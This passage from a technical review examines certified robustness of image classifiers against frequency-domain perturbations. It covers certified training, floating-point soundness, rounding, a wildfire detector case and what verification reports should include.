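|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 49 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| All 1,024 | 1.21 | 0.001 | 11.8 |

With the pixel radius fixed, the brightness-only classifier seems 87 times as robust with 49 free coefficients as with one, although the classifier is unchanged. The equally sensitive classifier seems to become more robust up to 49 free coefficients and less robust after that. With e fixed, its drop grows in proportion to the number of free coefficients.

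In the Fourier case, if each coefficient's change stays within a disc of radius ρ/d, where ρ is the pixel radius and d the number of free coefficients, the largest drop in a linear classifier's margin equals ρ times its average sensitivity over the permitted frequencies. Enlarging the mask to permit more frequencies increases the drop only if the margin is more sensitive, on average, to the new frequencies than to the old ones. An experiment calibrated this way measures something close to average sensitivity across a band, but many readers will take the graph to show the cumulative effect of freeing more coefficients.

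The calibration does not force verified accuracy to fall along this axis, so a fall is informative. It could occur because the network is more sensitive to the added frequencies, or because the verifier's bounds get looser as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy under attack can help separate these causes. If it also falls, at least part of the loss in robustness is real. If it stays high while verified accuracy collapses, the cause is still unclear, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

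The graph also can't be converted into one with a fixed e. If e stayed at its one-coefficient value, every box over more coefficients would contain the calibrated box for those coefficients, so true robust accuracy would be the same or lower. If e stayed at its 49-coefficient value, every box over fewer coefficients would fit inside the calibrated one, so true robust accuracy would be the same or higher.

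### Training against the worst coefficients

Certified training makes the verifier's bound part of the quantity that training minimises. Awasthi and colleagues had already trained classifiers for certified robustness in the DCT basis, but through randomized smoothing. Hanspal and colleagues did it with bound propagation, in four steps for each batch of images:

1. Build the encoding layer for each image.
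2. Propagate the coefficient limits through the layer and the network to get a lower bound on the margin over each rival label.
3. Compute the loss as if every margin were at its lower bound.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce that loss, leaving the encoding layer alone.

The loss in step 3 is at least as large as the loss on any image in the perturbation set, and how much larger depends on the bounds. Take the four-pixel ramp and linear classifier from earlier sections, with e = 0.13 and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)). The loss on the unaltered ramp is 0.64. The largest loss over the box is 0.69, but IBP with separate pixel intervals gives 0.91. Training on this looser bound would push the classifier toward robustness to perturbations outside the set and make it fit the data less well.

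Such penalties can overwhelm a network that has not yet learned anything, so the bound starts small and grows. In most runs, it grew from epoch 11 to epoch 140 along an S-shaped curve,

t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + (1 − t)^1.5),

where t is the fraction of the schedule completed and the result is the fraction of the final bound. A quarter of the way through, the bound is at 16% of its final value. It reaches 50% at the halfway point and 84% at three quarters.

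Hanspal and colleagues trained with two bounding methods, IBP and one they abbreviate as FB. IBP needed about 500 epochs, because its loose bounds restrict the network more severely and the perturbation bound had to grow more gradually. It also needed a special weight initialisation and an extra regularisation term to converge faster. FB took 150 epochs. The abbreviation probably stands for the forward-backward mode of auto_LiRPA, which expresses hidden values as linear functions of the inputs. This takes more computation as the number of inputs rises, so a mask with few coefficients suits it well. An epoch of IBP takes less computation than an epoch of FB, so the epoch counts alone do not show which method takes less overall.

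### A gain of "up to 50%"

The paper's abstract reports that certified training improved verified robustness against the frequency specifications by up to 50%, but does not specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the starting value. If a network started at 40% verified accuracy, a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90%, while a relative gain of 50% would bring it to 60%.

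The 50% figure seems more likely to mean percentage points than a relative increase. "Up to" implies that it was the largest gain in any setting. Where the verifier could prove almost nothing about the original network, even a modest improvement would be a large relative gain. Going from 4% to 10%, for example, is a 150% increase. A maximum relative gain of 50% would be possible only if every starting point were fairly high or every improvement on a low one were tiny. This is an inference from the wording, and the unit is unconfirmed.

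On either reading, the figure is for the best case. Hanspal and colleagues also trained and verified the networks on the same specifications, so the gain does not show how well training for one band protects against changes in another.

### Does a narrower set cost less accuracy?

Certified training on pixel balls usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Hanspal and colleagues argue that a user who expects only certain frequencies to change can train for those alone and lose less accuracy. There is good theoretical reason to expect this when the coefficient box lies inside the pixel ball. A network's worst-case loss over the box is then no higher than over the ball, so training for the box is less demanding.

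For a linear classifier with weights a, training subtracts the largest possible drop from the margin. For the coefficient box, that drop is again e times the sum of |(Fa)_k| over the mask, so the penalty discourages sensitivity only to the permitted frequencies. In the four-pixel example, it applies to the coefficient of 0.765 but not to the one of 1.848, so the classifier can keep using fine detail. For the pixel ball, the drop is ρ · Σ |a_i|, summed over every pixel, which discourages every nonzero weight.

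A lower worst-case loss does not guarantee higher standard accuracy, and the effect depends on the frequency band. Natural photographs have much of their content at low frequencies, so a training penalty there may suppress features the network needs. Any gain in accuracy could be small when the mask covers a wide range of low frequencies and the perturbation bounds are large.

The direct evidence for the claim is also weaker than the argument for it. Hanspal and colleagues make the claim while discussing the DCT experiment, which includes no network trained on DCT coefficients. They also report Fourier-trained networks, which are more relevant, but they trained the pixel-certified network with another group's method and code. A difference in standard accuracy could therefore come from the training method as well as from the perturbation set.

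Dettmer and colleagues' experiments with audio filters give some indirect support. They trained a separate transformer for each filter strength from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training with even very weak filters made the models much more accurate under attack, and the loss of accuracy on clean sounds stayed reasonable at small training strengths. Each model became less robust once the attack exceeded the strength it was trained on. However, they used adversarial training, which gives no certificate, and did not compare it with training against independent changes to every spectrogram element.

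Training a network against perturbations in one frequency band can also leave it vulnerable to other perturbations. For example, the network that Awasthi, Yu and colleagues trained against DCT attacks did far worse under pixel attacks than the one they trained against pixel attacks. The accuracy preserved by training for a band is useful only if the user correctly predicts which frequencies will change.

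### From day towards night

Hanspal and colleagues also tested the perturbation that moves a daytime image's Fourier amplitudes towards those of a night image. They trained one CNN7 on CODaN's daytime images and another on daytime images altered in the frequency domain to look like night. They then attacked and verified both networks under this perturbation, using night images that neither had seen.

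The network trained on altered images had higher verified accuracy, as one would expect from training that resembled the test. For both networks, though, the verifier could prove robustness only for small shifts towards night. Hanspal and colleagues attribute this to the large change in brightness and the lack of certified training.

Suppose the day image has an average pixel value of 0.5 and the night image 0.2. The average falls in proportion to α, the fraction of the way from day to night. By this rough calculation, it drops by nearly 8 brightness steps at α = 0.1, about as much as the usual pixel bound allows, and by 76 at α = 1.

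Loose bounds may also have contributed. This perturbation has only one input, α, so it suits input splitting, which worked well on the single-input filters in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Splitting might extend the certificates towards night or find real failures where the bounds are now inconclusive.

Hanspal and colleagues left certified training for this perturbation to future work, because rebuilding the encoding layer for every batch would take too long.

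### Replication and later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication by December 2026, although Hanspal and colleagues released their code, trained models and configuration files, including the DCT version.

Dettmer and colleagues cite the paper as a precedent for perturbations in which pixels do not vary independently, but they study attacks on audio networks and do not rerun the image experiments or compute certificates. Zhou and colleagues also aim to certify robustness in a frequency domain, but their point-cloud method uses voting over subsets of points, so it does not test the paper's encoding layer or training method.

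The most similar tools are VeriS and VeriDou, which also put a perturbation layer in front of a network. Neither cites the 2025 frequency paper, though VeriDou cites earlier work by Hanspal and Lomuscio on generative models. Duong lists the same four authors for both tools, so they represent one research effort. Brückner and Lomuscio use a similar layer for blur, and their work shares an author with the frequency paper. These projects support the general idea of prepending a layer, but none checks the accuracies Hanspal and colleagues reported for bounded frequency coefficients.

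Certified training has had the least follow-up from other researchers. VeriS and VeriDou verify existing networks, and Duong and colleagues leave training against several kinds of perturbation to future work. The evidence for the reported gain of up to 50% therefore still comes from one paper and one network design.

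## What does such a certificate guarantee for a deployed system?

A verifier works with a stored image and a mathematical description of a network. A deployed system also has a camera, software that prepares each image, and a processor that rounds its results. In full, a certificate for nine free coefficients might read as follows.

*Let x be test image 412, a 32-by-32 greyscale picture with pixel values divided by 255. Let f be the network in a named file, including its first step, which subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25. Then f predicts the same class for x and for every image x + F_M^T c in which each of the nine entries of c lies between −0.0688 and 0.0688.*

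F_M contains the nine lowest-frequency patterns of the orthonormal DCT. Retraining the network, changing its first step or widening a limit requires a new proof.

### Wrong labels and untested images

A certificate does not require the predicted class to be correct. If f classifies a ship as an aeroplane, a verifier may well prove that it does so throughout the box. Verified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have. An attacker can also change an image by more than the certificate allows, until the network assigns the same wrong class throughout the box around the altered image. A verifier run on that image would then issue a valid certificate for the wrong class.

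A deployed system receives an altered image z but not the clean image x, so it cannot look up a certificate for x. It can instead run the verifier on the box around z. Because the box is symmetric, if z = x + F_M^T c, then x = z − F_M^T c, so x lies in a box of the same size around z. A proof for that box therefore shows that x would get the same class as z. This argument fails where clipping has changed z, and it requires running the verifier on every incoming image.

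Without such runs, the user has only verified accuracy, which is an average over a test set. Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 test images that the network also classifies correctly. The 95% confidence interval for verified accuracy on new images from the same source is then about 57% to 63%. The user can't tell from this average which new images are safe, and the rate can differ widely between classes, such as 85% for trucks and 35% for cats.

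### Between the camera and the network

The size of the change that e describes depends on where in the software it is applied. During normalisation, for example, subtracting a mean does not affect a perturbation, but dividing by 0.25 makes it four times as large. If a user applies the limit of 0.0688 after this step, the certificate covers coefficient changes of only 0.0172 on the original scale, and the enclosing radius falls from 8/255 to 2/255.

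Resizing also changes the scale of the coefficients. If software shrinks a 64-by-64 picture to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of four pixels, the first coefficient of a uniform brightening by t falls from 64t to 32t, and the other low-frequency coefficients also shrink by about half. A limit measured on the camera's pictures is therefore about twice the corresponding limit at the network's input.

Careless resizing can also turn high frequencies into low ones. If the software keeps every second column, a pattern that brightens the even columns by t and darkens the odd ones by t reaches the network as a uniform change. So a low-frequency mask at the network's input does not imply that fine detail at the camera is harmless. Since resizing is linear, the user can define the coefficients at camera resolution and have the encoding layer compute Rx + RF_M^T c, where R is the resizing matrix. The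 certificate then applies to the image the camera records.

Colour conversion mixes the channels. In the conversion that JPEG files normally use, blue equals brightness plus 1.772 times a colour-difference channel. If each coefficient in both channels can change by up to e, a blue coefficient can change by up to 2.772e.

Most image files store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more of the 255 steps. On the common sRGB curve, stray light worth 5% of full brightness raises a dark pixel (at 1% of full brightness) by 44 steps but a lighter one (at 50%) by only 8. Haze that is smooth in the scene therefore changes the stored pixels by amounts that follow the outlines of objects, which produces high-frequency coefficients that a low-frequency mask excludes. The user can model the haze before the curve is applied and have the verifier treat the curve as a non-linear layer, or measure the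 haze's effect on stored pixels and include the frequencies found there in the mask.

### Which 8-bit images are in the box?

Software usually stores pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If x is such an 8-bit image, it is the only one in the box. Any other would differ from x by a whole number of steps at every pixel, and slow cosines cannot produce such changes. In a row of 32 pixels, the values of the lowest non-constant cosine at the first two pixels are in the ratio 1 to 2cos(π/32) − 1, which is irrational. Comparing pixels in mirror-image positions extends this argument to all combinations of the nine patterns, leaving only uniform shifts. A uniform shift to another 8-bit image must be at least one step, but the box allows only 0.55 of a step.

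Taken literally, this certificate covers no altered 8-bit image. The user presumably wants it to cover images from the box after rounding, but these lie slightly outside the box. Certifying the combined set x + F_M^T c + r from Duong and colleagues fixes this, with a noise allowance ρ of half a step, or 1/510, for each pixel in r. This set contains the rounded version of every image in the box.

Allowing for rounding has little effect in the four-pixel example. With an enclosing radius of 8/255, changes to the coefficients can lower the margin by 0.021 and rounding can lower it by another 0.008, well short of the 0.1 available. The effect can be greater in a larger image, because rounding can change every pixel at once and the verifier has 1,024 extra inputs.

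A user can avoid the extra inputs with a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how much the margin can change per unit of l2 distance. Rounding moves a 1,024-pixel image by an l2 distance of at most 32/510, or about 0.063, so it is enough to prove that every margin over the original box exceeds 0.063L.

The noise allowance can cover any error that makes a small, bounded change to the network's input. If a camera rounds pixel values, then software averages blocks of pixels and rounds the result, the two rounding errors add up to at most one step. Bicubic resizing can enlarge the first error because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between pixels, its weights in each direction are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so an error of half a step can grow to 0.78 of a step in two dimensions.

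### Rounding inside the network

A noise allowance on the pixels does not generally cover rounding errors in later layers. A processor using 32-bit floating-point numbers keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the processor subtracts first. Most verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN, assume that the network computes with exact real numbers.

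Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this assumption matters for three fully connected networks, using a certifier that accepts an image if its margin exceeds L times the l2 radius. Some certificates were false in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over 8-bit images found no false certificates at the radii people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3.

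Ordinary networks may be safe in practice, but someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray altered the MNIST network so that large numbers cancelled near its output. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

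In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of arithmetic operations, and every verifier they tested missed some of this behaviour. A certificate for a network file from an untrusted source therefore offers little protection unless the verifier models the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

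Murray corrects for rounding error by computing an upper bound on the total and subtracting it from the margin. This lowered verified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the errors in a more precise run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The method certified no inputs with 16-bit arithmetic.

These certificates also apply to DCT coefficients, because the orthonormal transform preserves l2 length. If nine coefficients can each change by up to e, the corners of the resulting box lie 3e from its centre, so an MNIST certificate of radius 0.3 covers every such box with e up to 0.1. Certificates that account for floating-point arithmetic are therefore already available for small boxes and fully connected networks. The published certificates of Hanspal and colleagues are for a convolutional network and do not account for floating-point arithmetic.

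Rounding errors in the certifier can also make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a two-neuron network with weights so small that another group's certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz constant to zero. That certifier then certified every output as robust at every radius, although the network is highly sensitive near an input of zero. The paper's certifier avoids this error by using exact fractions.

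Verifying the program that runs the network would close more of the gap, but the tools are far from ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and was inconclusive on the rest. For the larger networks, which came from a verification competition, the average share of correct answers was 3% in one category and zero in the other.

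Their work also shows that a program can behave differently from the exact mathematics. The activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases when computed exactly, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls slightly just above x = 15. When Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C, they could not reproduce the known counterexamples for 2 of 208 problems, which is a low rate but still matters because a proof should have no exceptions.

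### Certified radii in fog and snow

Natural changes can take an image far outside its certified set. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) studied this for smoothed classifiers in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*. They computed new certificates for corrupted test images and grouped the corruptions by frequency. The low-frequency group consisted of brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The mid-frequency group was mostly blur, and the high-frequency group included pixel noise and JPEG compression.

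The table gives average certified l2 radii, counting each misclassified image as zero. "Standard" means training with Gaussian noise. FourierMix is the paper's training method, which randomly changes Fourier amplitudes and phases. The models in the FourierMix rows were also trained with a term that rewards consistent predictions.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
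| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.600 | 0.155 | 0.228 | 0.385 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.751 | 0.242 | 0.389 | 0.564 |

Low-frequency corruptions cut the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet with standard training. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are weakest at high ones, so training with noise mainly makes a network ignore fine detail. They report a similar weakness in networks certified with interval bound propagation (IBP).

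The original certificates never covered fog, so these results do not contradict them. A radius of 0.461 on a CIFAR-10 image covers a uniform brightening of about two steps, and a radius of 0.600 on an ImageNet photograph covers less than half a step. The falls are also partly due to the network misclassifying some corrupted images, which then lose their certificates.

FourierMix raised every average certified radius, but on ImageNet the radius still fell by 68% under low-frequency corruptions. Much of the improvement came from the consistency term. Adding only that term to standard training raised the low-frequency ImageNet radius from 0.155 to 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the full FourierMix method.

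Some later work certifies a set of perturbations defined by the natural change itself, including the 2025 framework for Fourier coefficients and the 2026 tools for blur. This addresses the problem more directly than a larger l2 ball would, but it does not measure whether smoothed classifiers have become better at handling weather.

### Blur in a wildfire detector

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a system that looks for wildfires from aircraft, in a joint project between the Hebrew University and the company Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared images. They verified a second network, which compares two successive 25-by-25-pixel crops and scores the chance of a new fire.

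They first checked that making a fire brighter never lowers its score below the starting value. To do this, they prepended a linear layer that adds the fire's pattern to a real background. The layer's single input is the fire's strength, which ranges from one to two times the original. They then checked the effect of blur, because a distant fire is almost a point and the sensor's optics spread its light over a 5-by-5 patch. This check has four inputs, and the verifier had to prove that the score stays above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of blur width, brightness and position within a pixel.

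| | Brightness | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexamples | 877 | 212 |
| Timeouts | 0 | 1,251 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all the brightness problems in under five minutes each, but left 62% of the blur problems unsolved after four hours. (The paper's text also mentions 1,698 blur problems, but the results add up to 2,011.) The reported average time for blur problems, 2,188 seconds, counts every timeout as zero. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours.

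The number of inputs probably explains part of the difference. Splitting each input's range into 16 pieces gives 16 cases for brightness and 65,536 for blur. But the blur problems also had an extra network in front of the detector, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. The 877 brightness counterexamples may not all be missed alarms, because a stronger fire that scores slightly below its starting value counts as a failure even if the alarm still sounds.

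The verifier could not handle the sensor maker's blur formula, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small extra network to imitate it. The network's errors on held-out examples were below the sensor's noise level. The proofs apply to this imitation, and tests on examples cannot rule out a larger error on other inputs. If someone could prove a limit on the difference between the network and the formula, a noise allowance on the 25 pixels would cover it. They plan to verify the blur network in future work.

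### Limits from measurements

Realistic limits can come from the sensor maker's formula. Without a formula, a user can photograph the same scenes with and without the expected change, using a fixed camera. The difference between two such pictures gives a list of coefficient changes. The user puts the large ones in the mask and adds whatever the masked patterns cannot reproduce to the noise allowance.

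Measured limits often differ greatly between coefficients. If haze brightens a 32-by-32 picture by up to 20 steps, the first coefficient needs a limit of 2.51, which is 36 times the e of 0.0688 calibrated to 8/255. As with JPEG, each coefficient then needs its own limit.

Measurements can also show how often future changes will fall outside the set:

1. Use a first batch of picture pairs to choose the mask, a typical size for each coefficient's change, and a typical size for the leftover pixel changes.
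2. For each of n new pairs, divide every measured change by its typical size and record the largest ratio.
3. Multiply all the typical sizes by the largest ratio found in any pair, and use the results as the limits.

If the next pair comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 pairs is equally likely to have the largest ratio. The next change therefore falls outside the limits with probability at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for 999 pairs. If at least 60% of images are correctly classified and robust over the set, the system will correctly classify at least 59.9% of altered images. Neighbouring frames of one video are too similar to count as separate pairs.

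Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn the set of perturbations from data instead. A generative network turns an image and a short code into an altered image, and the verifier checks every code up to a given norm. The network can represent changes, such as snow, that no simple formula describes. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, though a counterexample can show whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A cosine basis avoids this dependence because it isn't trained, but it may need many coefficients to describe snow.

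Both approaches rely on future conditions resembling the measured ones. After a new lens, an ageing lamp or a change of season, the proof still holds, but more real perturbations may fall outside the set it covers. The images may also change, and then verified accuracy on the old test set no longer predicts performance.

The user can check for drift by repeating the paired photographs on a schedule. If the limits came from 999 pairs and there is no drift, the chance that three or more of the next 100 pairs fall outside them is less than one in a thousand. If the user then changes the limits, only wider ones need new proofs.

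### Natural changes and attackers

A narrow set built this way describes input changes that will occur in deployment. It is also easier to verify than a pixel ball that contains it, and training for it probably reduces accuracy less.

The main objection is that an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, will choose a change outside the certified set. A low-frequency mask leaves the attacker free to change every other frequency, including those that networks are known to be sensitive to. Training for the narrow set does not protect against such changes, as the pixel attacks on the DCT-trained network of Awasthi, Yu and colleagues showed.

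Wu and colleagues assign norm balls to malicious threats and learned sets to natural changes, which seems right for most systems. A narrow certificate is useful evidence that a traffic camera will work in haze, but poor evidence that it will keep working if someone can edit its pictures. The certificate can still be useful against an attacker with limited means, such as someone who controls only the room lights. Even then, the user has to check how those lights can change the image after resizing and colour conversion.

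A noise allowance of one step gives some protection at every frequency, but attacks often use eight steps. A user who expects deliberate attacks should also certify a full pixel ball, or report how the network performs under attacks outside the mask.

### What a report should include

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, names the lack of clear criteria as one of the obstacles to using certificates in practice. For a certificate on transform coefficients, readers need at least the following details:

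- How many images the user tested and how they were chosen, with separate counts for correct images with proofs, wrong images with proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases.
- The exact network file and every preprocessing step, in order, including where the perturbation enters.
- The transform's type, scaling and size, whether it covers the whole image or blocks, and how it treats colour.
- The mask, the numerical limit on each coefficient, any clipping, and the noise allowance.
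- The radii of the enclosing and inscribed pixel balls, even when the second is zero.
- The verifier's version, settings and time limit, and the arithmetic it assumes, along with the precision and hardware of the deployed system. For randomized smoothing, readers need the noise level, the number of samples and the failure probability instead of the time limit.
- The source and date of the limits, the number of measurements behind them, and the conditions that would require new ones.
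- The results of attacks outside the certified set.

A certificate's guarantee also depends on how software reads the network file. Daggitt (2026) points out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB, a standard language for verification problems, relied on network files in the ONNX format, whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. The new version gives the language a precise meaning that does not depend on any one ONNX version. Until tools adopt the new version, a report should name the versions of both formats, because the same file may not describe exactly the same network in later software.
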